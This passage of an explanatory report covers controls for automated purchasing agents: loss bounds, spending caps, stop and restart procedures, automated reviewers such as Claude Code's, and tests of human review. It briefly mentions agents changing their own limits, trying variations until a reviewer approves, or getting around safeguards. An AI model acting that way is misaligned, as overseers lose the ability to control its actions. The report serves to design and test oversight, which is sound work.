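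In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) used finer data on 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two later years. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on one day of unusual speculation. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen just before an event, and larger price jumps were associated with smaller trading volumes. They concluded that the main cause was a brief shortage of offers, regardless of who sent the order that exposed it.

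Under either explanation, nobody had time to intervene, so any protection had to be in place beforehand. The later studies add that a limit that suits a normal day can be too loose when few sellers are left. EU trading rules require firms to adjust their limits for this. Wexmoor's freight agent would face the same problem in a storm, when an ordinary number of bookings might take every remaining lorry on a route and push up the price of each.

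### What differs in supply chains

A purchasing department has more time to stop a mistaken order than Knight had, because castings take weeks to make and ship, while shares trade in a fraction of a second. If Wexmoor's agent orders too many castings on Monday and the foundry doesn't pour the metal until Thursday, a planner who steps in before then can still prevent most of the waste. But the order may bind Wexmoor as soon as the foundry's system accepts it, and the foundry may then charge for cancellation.

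The goods are also harder to resell than shares. Knight lost only about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions because other investors would buy the shares. Castings made to Wexmoor's drawings may be worth only their scrap value to anyone else. A purchasing agent can therefore do serious damage even if it acts much more slowly than a trading system.

No exchange can halt an agent's purchases or cancel its orders with 400 suppliers. Wexmoor could ask its largest suppliers to provide some of this protection, for example by holding its orders for confirmation whenever a day's total exceeds twice the usual amount. Suppliers could still apply this limit if Wexmoor's own controls failed, much as an exchange can cut off a broker.

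### An upper bound on the loss

The possible loss from a fast error depends on three quantities. Let r be the rate at which an agent can spend money on wrong orders, u the share of that money the company cannot recover, and T the time from the first wrong order until no more can go out. The agent spends r × T before it stops, so

loss = r × u × T

Suppose an agent can spend €100,000 a minute, 30% is unrecoverable, and the company needs 45 minutes to notice and respond, as long as Knight took. The loss is then €100,000 × 0.3 × 45 = €1.35 million. To hold it to €200,000, the company can solve for the spending rate:

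r = €200,000 / (0.3 × 45) ≈ €14,800 a minute

It could instead respond faster or negotiate better cancellation terms, as the table shows (apart from the 45 minutes, all figures here are invented).

| Change | Spending a minute | Unrecoverable share | Time to stop | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100,000 | 30% | 45 minutes | €1.35 million |
| Cap the rate | €14,800 | 30% | 45 minutes | €200,000 |
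| Stop faster | €100,000 | 30% | 6 minutes 40 seconds | €200,000 |
| Improve cancellation terms | €100,000 | 4.4% | 45 minutes | €200,000 |
| Halve all three | €50,000 | 15% | 22.5 minutes | €169,000 |

Halving all three divides the loss by eight, which may be easier than improving any one of them nearly sevenfold.

The result is an upper bound only if each quantity is a worst case. The rate has to be the fastest the controls allow, even if the agent normally spends far less. The unrecoverable share has to reflect a bad market, in which suppliers refuse to take goods back. The formula also leaves out stopped production and other firms' losses.

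The time to stop includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and cutting off the orders. Knight's staff noticed the problem early but kept the router running while they looked for the cause. Letting any planner stop the agent before anyone understands the fault would remove most of that delay. Finding the cause can take much longer than 45 minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to trace an intrusion at another company to its own agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

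A cap on total spending limits the loss however long a fault lasts. If 30% of the spending is unrecoverable, an agent capped at €667,000 can lose at most about €200,000. Wexmoor's €8 million limit on undelivered orders works roughly like this. Undelivered orders normally total €6 million, so a runaway agent could add €2 million and lose €600,000 before the limit stopped it, provided no deliveries made room for more. Lowering the limit to €6.67 million would reduce the loss to about €200,000, but an ordinary busy week might then trigger it. A cap of €14,800 a minute would cause less trouble, because Wexmoor's usual €600,000 of daily orders would take only about 41 minutes to send and its suppliers accept orders until 4 p.m.

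The same formula applies to slow errors. The faulty forecast described earlier added €24,000 a day to Wexmoor's orders for 130 working days. If 30% of that spending were unrecoverable, the loss would be €936,000, over two-thirds of the loss from the fast agent. A cap on spending per minute would not reduce this loss. A weekly comparison of stock with the production plan would cut the error's duration to about five working days and the loss to €36,000.

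### Operating limits and their gaps

*A limit per order* catches an extra zero in a quantity but does not stop a large number of small orders, and Knight's router sent millions of them. Knight also limited how far an order's price could be from the current market price. That limit did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the loss, and it would not have stopped orders at ordinary prices. At Wexmoor, a price limit would likewise allow an order for 5,000 seals instead of 500 if the price per seal was normal.

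*Limits per period* restrict how fast an agent can act, and *limits on the total* restrict how much exposure it can accumulate, including through the gradual shifts that call for triggers on cumulative totals. Both depend on an up-to-date count. If Wexmoor's system counts an order only when the supplier confirms it, an agent that places 300 orders in a minute can pass every check before the first confirmation arrives. The system should count each order when the agent sends it and subtract it if the supplier declines.

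Another useful check is to compare a system's output with its input. The SEC criticised Knight for not doing this with its router, where the comparison would have shown far more shares going out than customers had ordered. Wexmoor could compare the parts on order with those its production plan requires. This would also catch repeated orders like those in the vending-machine simulation. But if the production plan and the orders come from the same faulty forecast, the comparison will not reveal the error.

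Any limit will sometimes block a sound order, as a budget cap set too low would in the Beer Game. EU trading rules allow a firm to release a blocked order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must first check the order, and a designated person must authorise it. A planner at Wexmoor could similarly release an urgent €9,000 order for motors without changing the agent's €5,000 limit.

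*A list of approved counterparties* stops an agent buying from a fraudulent or unknown supplier. It doesn't limit how much the agent buys, and it can fail if a fraudster changes an approved supplier's bank details. It can also block the only supplier that still has stock during a shortage. Wexmoor could approve a few reserve suppliers in advance, with low limits, so nobody has to check a new company during a disruption.

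*A cancellation period* in the contract lowers the unrecoverable share. Suppose suppliers that receive 60% of the agent's spending let Wexmoor cancel free of charge for two hours. If Wexmoor can stop the agent and send the cancellations within that time, only the other 40% of spending is at risk. The overall unrecoverable share then falls from 30% to 12%, and the €1.35 million loss in the earlier example falls to €540,000.

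Cancellation rights are least reliable after a large mistaken order, when a company most needs them. The supplier may immediately order materials of its own and then resist a cancellation that leaves it with the cost. Someone also has to send the cancellation in time, which is unlikely if the agent places the order at 2 a.m. and the planners arrive at eight. Even in share trading, a kill function cancels only orders that have not yet been executed.

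*Staged execution* means carrying out a small part of a decision and checking the result before continuing. Wexmoor's agent might order 1,000 castings and release the other 9,000 only after the foundry has confirmed the drawing and the delivery date. The company may lose a volume discount, and the first stage cannot reveal errors that appear later, such as an overestimate of demand. The check between stages is essential. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time, but nobody checked whether every server had received it.

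### Stops, fallbacks and restarts

An automatic stop has to work without anyone noticing the problem first. EU rules require trading firms to count how often an algorithm repeats a strategy and disable the system after a set number of repetitions. Staff must receive an alert within five seconds of the event, but the system must stop even if nobody reads it. Wexmoor could set its ordering agent to stop automatically when it orders the same part three times in a day, or when an hour's spending exceeds four times the normal amount.

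An automatic stop can monitor the wrong quantity, as it would have in Wiener's bottle factory if the owner had limited the machines' speed. It can also react too slowly. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that even a fully automatic control fails when harm arrives faster than the control can react. They add that limits set in advance are sufficient by themselves only if someone has fully described the system and the situations it may encounter. A full description is possible for a car's fuel injection, but much harder for an automated purchasing agent that reads suppliers' emails.

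Stopping the agent may not stop the orders it has already placed. If 200 of them are in a queue that another program sends to suppliers, the stop has to cover the queue as well. The program that enforces the stop should be outside the agent's control, because otherwise the agent could change its own limits. It also helps to know which agent placed each order, as EU rules require for trading algorithms. Wexmoor could then stop the faulty agent and keep booking freight.

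*A safe fallback* determines what happens after the stop. For a purchasing system, it might be the last plan a person approved, such as last week's order schedule for the most important parts. A company must test a fallback before relying on it. Knight tried to return to its earlier software, but that version contained the fault. An old purchasing plan can also be wrong, because it may include orders to a supplier that has since closed or for parts the faulty agent has already bought. Wexmoor should compare the plan with current stock and open orders before using it.

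A fallback can also depend on people who are no longer there. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions, which works only if somebody notices it has stopped. If an ordering agent stops on a Friday evening and no one checks the system until Monday, the plant might have no motors on Tuesday.

Fewer people should be allowed to restart an automated system than to stop it. An unnecessary hour-long stop usually costs little, but restarting before anyone has found the fault can repeat the loss. At Wexmoor, any planner might be allowed to stop the ordering agent, but only the purchasing manager or a named deputy could restart it, and only after someone who doesn't depend on the agent's results had confirmed the repair.

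If the agent restarted without limits after three days without orders, it would find hundreds of parts below their targets and try to order about €1.8 million of parts at once. It would also reorder any parts that planners had ordered by telephone but not entered. Wexmoor should therefore enter all manual orders first, then restart the agent with a few suppliers and lower limits. At €14,800 a minute, the backlog would take about two hours to clear, which leaves time to examine the first orders.

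### Automated reviewers

Fixed limits don't account for whether an order makes sense in its context, and people cannot read every order. An automated reviewer can do some of this checking as fast as the agent acts. A detailed example is the coding agent Claude Code, whose reviewer blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands.

Anthropic says that actions that only read information and edits inside the user's own project skip the reviewer. Riskier actions go through two stages. A quick filter first decides only whether to block the action, and leans towards blocking. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. A slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, which reduced wrong blocks to 0.4%. But it also let through some actions that should have been blocked, raising the share of such actions missed from 6.6% to the 17% mentioned earlier.

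At those rates, Wexmoor's reviewer would wrongly block about 25 of 300 daily orders with the quick filter alone, and about one with both stages. The rates for purchase orders could be quite different, but a company will still have to balance missing bad orders against blocking good ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily approved deleting its history. Purchasing instructions can be just as vague. If a planner writes "make sure we have enough motors for the spring", an automated reviewer might treat this as approval for a €60,000 order. The purchasing system should therefore record the specific amounts, parts and dates approved.

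Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the information the agent has read. This makes the reviewer harder to mislead, but unable to tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it. That would be a serious problem in purchasing, because whether to order 5,000 seals depends on how many are in stock. A reviewer of orders needs the stock figure, preferably from a source that the agent doesn't use.

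A reviewer can look much better than it is when it shares errors with the agent it checks. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 orders are seriously wrong, 60 because the agent misread something and 40 because the stock records were wrong. A reviewer that uses the same records might catch 90% of the misreadings but none of the record errors, for an overall detection rate of 54%. A test that planted only misreadings would put the rate at 90%. Adding a second reviewer with the same abilities and records would raise detection to at most 60%, even if the two together caught every misreading. A monthly stock count by a person could raise it further by finding errors in the records.

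Shared training may have a similar effect. Claude Code's reviewer is itself a Claude model, so it may have some of the same blind spots as the agent it checks, though Anthropic's results don't measure how many. A company can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer, or a simple program for checks that need only arithmetic. A program that compares an order with the past year's average has weaknesses too, but they are unlikely to be the same as the agent's.

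Someone must be accountable for the automated reviewer's rules. Anthropic writes the part that determines how the reviewer interprets actions and permissions, while users can change which systems it trusts, which actions it blocks and which exceptions it allows. A purchasing department that buys such a system therefore writes the rules jointly with the vendor. If the reviewer approves a ruinous order, the vendor can blame the company's exceptions, and the company can blame the vendor's model.

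The market access rule avoids this by leaving responsibility with the broker, even when the broker delegates some of the controls. Wexmoor could do the same by making the purchasing manager responsible for the reviewer's rules. She would sign off on every change and confirm once a year that someone has tested the rules. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, writing about defence and cybersecurity, argues that when people cannot verify decisions at a system's speed, more of the responsibility lies with those who decided what the system may do. The planner on duty may have no chance to read an order before it goes out.

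Automated review also needs a limit on how many refusals can occur before the system stops. Claude Code stops and prompts a person after three consecutive refusals or 20 in one session, and the program ends if nobody is available. This prevents an agent from trying variations until one is approved, but in a purchasing system it also stops ordering.

### The cost of stopping

A trading firm loses business whenever its software is disconnected, while a manufacturer that stops its replenishment agent eventually runs out of parts. Stopping the agent costs Wexmoor almost nothing at first, because a delay of a few hours still leaves time to order before the suppliers' 4 p.m. cut-off. Costs then rise quickly as spare stock runs down.

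In an invented example, a full day's halt delays 300 orders, and 1% of the delays cause shortages that cost €5,000 each, for a total of €15,000. A three-day halt delays 900 orders, and because stock is lower by then, 5% of the delays cause shortages, for a total of €225,000. If an alarm has a 10% chance of indicating a real fault, and the agent's limits cap the loss from a fault at €200,000, the expected loss from continuing is €20,000. Stopping for one day is therefore worthwhile, but stopping for three days costs more than the largest loss the fault could cause.

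Stopping the agent disrupts the plant much less if planners can place the most urgent orders themselves. If they can't, a manager will hesitate to stop an agent that seems to be making mistakes, and may restart it too early. At Wexmoor, preparing an order without the agent might take 12 minutes, so the six planners could complete 240 of the usual 300 orders in a day if they did nothing else. They would need a list of the parts the plant can't run without, so that the remaining 60 orders are for parts that can wait, such as bolts. They would also need current stock figures, suppliers' contact details and purchasing limits that still apply when the agent is off.

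A manual mode that has never been tested may not work. EU rules require trading firms to test their continuity arrangements every year, train staff in them and be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Wexmoor could switch off its ordering agent for one day each quarter and record how many orders the planners complete, what information the planners can't find and which shortages follow. It should run the first test on an ordinary weekday and, once that has gone well, run one on a busy weekday.

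Test data also has to be cleared before live operation resumes. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery exercise with test data, and one of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and restricted the system involved. It did not examine whether its other systems could send wrong orders, and ten months later one of them did.

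## Testing whether an approval process works

Knight's chief executive signed a certificate about the firm's controls a few months before they failed. A company can just as easily trust human reviewers who stop very few bad decisions, because the figures it usually collects about reviewers don't measure how many bad decisions they catch.

### Approval rates and review times

Suppose two teams at Brantholt, the invented retailer, each review 1,000 supplier contracts proposed by an agent, and 50 in each batch are seriously wrong. Both teams reject 3% of the proposals. (All figures for Brantholt and Wexmoor in this section are invented.)

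| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Seriously wrong proposals rejected | 25 | 5 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 5 | 25 |
| Seriously wrong proposals approved | 25 | 45 |
| **Detection rate** | **50%** | **10%** |

A manager who sees only the rejection rate would think the teams equally good. She could check whether the 30 rejections were justified, but she still wouldn't know how many bad contracts each team had approved. Even if she knew that 50 proposals were bad, she could conclude from the rejection rate alone only that each team, with its 30 rejections, had stopped at most 60% of them.

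Approval rates have the same weakness. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers judge for themselves.

Review times can expose obvious failures, such as a buyer approving a contract after two seconds without reading it. But a buyer may also spend 20 minutes on the agent's argument without opening the price list that contradicts it. Setting targets for review times or rejection rates makes them even less informative. If Brantholt told its teams to reject at least 5% of proposals, they could comply by rejecting more good ones.

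### A test with planted errors

To measure how often reviewers catch bad proposals, someone has to know which proposals are bad. Security services solve this with Threat Image Projection, which the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends as a model. The software shows X-ray screeners fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells them whether they caught each one. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests a similar exercise called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

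For a purchasing test, the faults should come from the company's own mistakes, such as contracts it had to renegotiate or invoices it disputed. Whoever prepares the test changes one fact in an otherwise sound proposal. A contract might commit Brantholt to twice the volume it expects to sell, or let the supplier raise prices without a cap. Some faults should be visible in the proposal itself and others only in a second document, in roughly the proportions that occur in practice. Another person should confirm that each fault is serious and that reviewers can get the evidence they need to recognise it. Otherwise, the test will count reasonable approvals as failures.

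Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives fairness as an example, because it has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. This makes it harder to use a planted error to test whether a manager treats a driver fairly than to test whether a buyer notices an uncapped price.

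The company must also keep the faulty proposals from taking effect. At Brantholt, the program that sends contracts to suppliers could keep a list of the planted proposals, hidden from reviewers, and refuse to send them. The company should test this block on a harmless proposal first. It should tell reviewers about the fault as soon as they have decided, before anyone calls the supplier or counts the goods as ordered.

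The non-binding guidance from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, is more cautious. It recommends a "forced error" mode that makes deliberate mistakes only in test environments, because a planted error in live operation could cause a real one. But reviewers in a test environment know why they are there and have no other work waiting, so they may catch more errors than they would when busy. The test environment is still the better choice for changes to bank accounts, where failing to block one planted error could be very expensive, though a live test gives a more realistic result for ordinary contracts.

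Staff should know that tests occur, but not when. Reviewers who discovered a secret test might stop trusting the company and might dismiss a real fault as another test. Announcing the tests may make reviewers more alert, which is useful while the tests continue, but the measured detection rate may no longer apply once they stop. Managers should avoid punishing single misses, because a reviewer who fears for her score can protect it by rejecting anything unusual.

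A fault counts as caught if the reviewer stops the proposal or asks a question that would expose the fault. The fault counts as missed if the proposal is approved automatically because nobody answered in time. The scorer should separately record cases where a reviewer stopped a faulty proposal for an unrelated reason, since that luck may not recur. The test also needs sound proposals, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault.

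### Working out the result

Over six months, Brantholt's buyers review 1,500 real contract proposals and 60 planted faulty ones. They stop 24 of the 60, so the measured detection rate is 40%. Chance alone could have moved this number up or down. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of planted faults, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting range is about 29% to 53%. If the contracts have the same costs and losses as the supplier contract in the earlier sign-off test, review breaks even at 18%, so it is worthwhile even at the bottom of the range. If the buyers had stopped four of only ten planted faults, the range would have been 17% to 69%, which includes the break-even rate, so the test would not have shown whether review was worthwhile.

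The mix of faults can affect the test result more than chance does. Suppose 24 of the planted faults were visible on the page and buyers stopped 20 of them, while the other 36 required a second document and buyers stopped only four. If nine in ten real faults require a second document, the detection rate in practice is 0.1 × 83% + 0.9 × 11%, or about 18%. Review would then only just break even, although buyers stopped 40% of the planted faults in the test. Brantholt could put the second document on the same screen and test again.

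At €1,200 a review, the 60 planted proposals cost Brantholt €72,000 in reviewers' time, about 4% of what it spends on reviewing the real ones. Wexmoor approves roughly one supplier contract a month, too few to plant 60 faults among. It would have to run a yearly exercise with old contracts instead and accept a wider range of uncertainty.

Langer and colleagues see a similar problem for small businesses that must comply with the AI Act. A checklist is cheap, but a business can use it only to confirm that reviewers have training and a stop button, not that they catch errors. Experiments measure effectiveness, but they require expertise and may have to be repeated when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when the checklist is inconclusive. For sign-off on expensive decisions, though, a company should run at least a small test even if it meets every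 item on the checklist, because the checklist can't measure detection.

### Sampling decisions that have taken effect

Nobody signs off Wexmoor's replenishment orders below €5,000, so there is no reviewer to test. Wexmoor can instead measure the agent's own error rate by drawing 300 orders at random from the roughly 19,000 it places in a quarter. Suppose a planner examines them and finds no serious fault. If 1% of all the orders were seriously wrong, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be

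0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Wexmoor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate for the quarter was below about 1%. When n orders contain no faults, this limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 fault-free orders. A single fault among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Sampling across the whole quarter makes the result depend less on any one day's forecast, but it still applies only to that quarter.

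The sample also provides little information about rare, very large losses. Suppose one order in 10,000 stops the plant and costs €2 million. That averages €200 an order, 20 times the €10 average from €1,000 mistakes in 1% of orders. A random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such an order. Wexmoor should therefore also examine all orders for parts that could stop the plant. The EDPS likewise recommends more sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and warns that sampling can miss errors concentrated in one group of cases.

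The planner who checks the sample may also miss faults. If she recognises only half of the serious ones, the limit rises from 1% to about 2%. To estimate how many she misses, Wexmoor can ask another planner to check the same orders without seeing her results. If each finds six faults, and four of these are found by both, the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 4 = 9, of which they have found eight. This assumes that they miss faults independently. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can correct for carelessness, but not if reviewers lack the understanding to recognise a type of failure. If neither planner knows that the forecast is wrong, both will pass the orders based on it, and the estimate will not include those orders.

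Sampling can also check the result of a planted-error test. Of Brantholt's 1,500 real proposals, the buyers rejected 45, and a later examination found that 30 of those were seriously wrong. A random sample of 300 from the 1,455 approved contracts contained nine serious faults, which suggests about 44 in total. The buyers stopped 30 of about 74, or 41% (range roughly 27% to 56%). This method uses real errors, so nobody has to guess what a realistic fault looks like. But reading the 300 contracts, which Brantholt has already signed, takes five times as much work as reviewing 60 planted ones.

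### Judging strategic decisions

Wexmoor may open only one distribution centre in ten years, so it can't calculate a detection rate for these decisions. It can learn more from each one by recording the forecasts behind it. A proposal for a new centre contains forecasts of volume, freight savings, building costs and the opening date, and most of them can be checked within two years. If the people and the agent give a range for each number that they expect to be right 80% of the time, about 16 of 20 ranges should contain the actual result. If only 12 do, the ranges are probably too narrow, because a result that low would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the forecasts were independent. Forecasts for the same project are often wrong together, so the evidence is weaker than the 3% figure suggests.

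*Reviews of past investments* compare what the company expected with what it got. They are easy to misread, because companies tend to choose projects whose forecasts are too high. Suppose two sites would each really earn €1 million a year, and each forecast is equally likely to be €500,000 too high or too low. Wexmoor picks the site with the higher forecast. At least one forecast is too high in three cases out of four, so the winning forecast averages

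0.75 × €1.5 million + 0.25 × €0.5 million = €1.25 million

The chosen site will fall short of its forecast by €250,000 on average, even though nobody was biased. A board that sees such a shortfall should lower its expectations for the next winning proposal before blaming the forecaster.

The review should include the rejected options, because a profitable investment can still have been the wrong choice. Suppose Wexmoor built the distribution centre described earlier and 180,000 pumps a year now pass through it. The centre gains €220,000 a year, but hiring space at €7.50 a pump would have gained €270,000. Wexmoor can make this comparison because the logistics firm still publishes its price, but it can't learn as much about a site where it never built. It should also follow up proposals it refused, for instance by checking whether demand reached the forecast. Otherwise, the record will leave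 out any proposals the directors were wrong to refuse.

In a *replay*, the company gives an old case to the agent, or to managers who weren't involved, with only the information available at the time. It can plant an error in the file, or compare the recommendation with what happened. A language model may have read about the outcome during training, so a case from after its training data ends is more reliable than a famous older one. People remember outcomes too, and changing names and places may not hide a closure that everyone in the company lived through.

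The directors may have decided well even if a recession halves demand a year after the centre opens. The reviewer should check whether the file contained a warning that the directors missed or ignored.

### Drills for stopping and restarting

A stop drill measures how long a company takes to stop a faulty agent. Wexmoor could connect a copy of its ordering agent to dummy supplier accounts, make the copy order the same part repeatedly, and show these orders on the planners' usual screen. An observer records when somebody notices, when somebody decides to stop the agent, and when the last order leaves the queue. Staff should know that drills happen, and a supervisor should be ready to prevent staff from cancelling real orders.

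Wexmoor's cap of €14,800 a minute was based on a stopping time of 45 minutes, which put the possible loss at €200,000. If a drill at six in the evening takes 95 minutes, the possible loss rises to €14,800 × 0.3 × 95, or about €422,000. Until the evening response improves, the cap should fall to about €7,000 a minute, which would still let a normal day's orders go out in under an hour and a half.

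The restart needs its own test. The organiser can leave one telephone order out of the purchasing records and see whether anyone notices before the agent orders the same parts again. AESIA treats stopping and recovery as separate requirements, and asks for both a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan that restores the process the system supported.

### Records and standards

An auditor who wants to repeat these calculations needs more than a list of approvals. For each proposal, the company should keep:

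- the screen the reviewer saw, and the data and the versions of the model, instructions and limits behind it;
- who reviewed it, when they opened it and decided, and how many other proposals were waiting;
- the agent's proposal, the final decision and the reason for any change;
- the eventual outcome, and whether the proposal was a planted test.

AESIA recommends recording both the system's action and the responsible person's final action, and the ICO wants organisations to log what reviewers considered. A company should write down its tests and pass marks before it sees the results. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible.

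European standards on these matters are still drafts. The one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. It has sections on retrospective review, testing for automation bias, reaction times, overloaded overseers and cases where people can't intervene in real time (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). It is meant mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service (BSI, *AI trustworthiness framework*). ISO's guidance standard for all types of organisation was in its final stages in June 2026 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*). Two standards on logging were also unfinished that month (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026).

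Regulators have reason to want clearer methods, because a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement in automated decisions inconsistently. The ICO's guidance concerns decisions about people, and the European standards serve the AI Act, so neither binds Wexmoor's ordinary purchasing, but the company can still use the tests.

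### Changing an agent's authority

Wexmoor should decide in advance which results will change its agent's authority. Its rules might look like this:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| No serious fault in 300 random orders or in the orders just below the limit | Consider raising the limit by one step |
| One serious fault in 300 | Keep the limit and draw another 300 |
| Three or more serious faults in 300 | Lower the limit and look for a common cause |
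| A stop drill takes longer than planned | Lower the spending rate the same day |
| A new model or new instructions | Return to the earlier, lower limit until a new sample is complete |
| Missing records for sampled orders | No increase |

The right response to a low detection rate depends on the stakes. If planners catch 15% of bad stock orders, Wexmoor can stop reviewing the orders and rely on its operating limits. Warehouse proposals have no safeguard besides the directors' review, so if directors catch 15% of the bad ones, Wexmoor should improve the review or stop using the agent's recommendation as the starting point.

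An agent can also become more independent without any change to the rules. Trumpler and colleagues therefore propose measuring autonomy continuously. Suppose Wexmoor's ordering agent consulted planners on 25% of its tasks in March and 8% in June. The agent may have learned from the planners' answers, or a software update may have made it consult them less often. Wexmoor should find out which before raising the limit, even if the latest 300 orders contain no faults.

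## Whether control by preset limits is still human oversight

A quarter without serious faults may justify raising the ordering agent's limit, but orders below that limit still take effect without anyone reading them first. Whether this counts as human oversight depends on the standard used. Operating limits alone would not meet the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition, which requires a person to monitor the system actively. Researchers have proposed other standards that a person can meet before the agent acts or after it has finished.

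### Two standards

The idea of *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Its supporters hold that people should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and morally responsible for them. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, they added the word "meaningful" because a person can do little to control a system that works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Lawyers still disagree about what the concept requires.

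*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control. One is *tracking*, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts and would act differently if they were different. The paper gives the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would therefore have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An automated purchasing agent could similarly place good orders for a year because of a pattern unrelated to what its company needs.

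*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and knows that others may hold her responsible for those effects. The condition fails if only the programmer understands the system and only the manager knows she may be held responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to be near the action in time or space. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control in this sense depends mainly on how well the system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, and less on anyone operating it directly. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present but not in control. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a company could fully control an agent that cheats suppliers.

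Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. Control works before or during an operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either sets policy for the system or examines what it has done, so that people can detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. By these definitions, an operating limit is a control, and a manager's yearly review of that limit is oversight. Each needs the other. For example, a manager who finds a fault can prevent the next one only through some control.

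### A reorder and a change of supplier

Suppose Wexmoor's ordering agent buys €1,500 of seals without sign-off. To check tracking, the company can ask what the agent would have done if Wexmoor had just decided to stop making the pump that uses those seals. The agent would not have ordered them if it checked the production plan and the plan showed the decision. If the decision was only in the managing director's email, the agent would have ordered them anyway. Wexmoor can test this by marking a pump as discontinued in a copy of the system.

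Tracing holds if the purchasing manager who approved the €5,000 limit knows that the agent relies on the forecast and the stock records, and expects to be held responsible if it orders parts nobody needs. If both conditions hold, the order is under meaningful human control even though no one read it. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the limit controls the order, and the quarterly sample of 300 orders provides the oversight.

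Suppose the agent moves all motor orders to the cheaper of the two approved makers, to save 3%. Each order may still be within its limit, but the relevant reasons now include the danger of depending on one maker and perhaps a director's promise to the other. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call such plans and commitments *distal* reasons, because they are further removed from any single act. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but ignores its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Wexmoor's agent would likewise respond to the price of each order and ignore the company's plan to keep two makers in business.

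Tracing could also fail, because the manager may not have realised that the limit allowed the agent to end a supply relationship as well as reorder parts. Requiring her to approve the switch would add human review, but she would still need to know what the agent had left out.

Instead of requiring sign-off, Wexmoor could tell the agent to keep both makers, or fix each maker's share by contract so that the agent never has to choose between them. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes where automated cars can't safely deal with cyclists.

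### Four positions

One option is for people to approve consequential acts one by one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people increase as users give up control. Actions that each seem safe can combine in harmful ways, and an agent might get around a safeguard. In 1980, computers falsely reported that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case supports human judgement, but it also shows how much that judgement depended on a separate source of information.

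Mitchell and colleagues oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond preset constraints, but they accept semi-autonomous agents and don't require a person to approve every action. Wexmoor's ordering agent would be semi-autonomous because it chooses among functions that people have given it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a stricter view from Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, who holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Applied to large purchases, this rule would let the approver consider facts that nobody anticipated when writing the limits, and correct mistakes before the supplier has received the order, when doing so is cheapest.

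A person can set goals and limits for a machine and leave individual decisions to it. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each meeting it declines is reasonable to decline, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. Approving the refusals one at a time might not reveal the pattern, and would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. They propose that the leader state in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. She then inspects the pattern of its decisions and revises her instructions.

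This requires considerations as well as operating limits. Wexmoor's €5,000 limit covers only what the agent may do, while "keep two motor makers in business" is a consideration. Baum and colleagues would not count limits as oversight if nobody inspects and revises them. They argue that oversight through advance instructions is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, but they think current agents probably don't meet its technical requirements. If a high-risk system needs such oversight and the requirements can't be met, they want the company to postpone using it.

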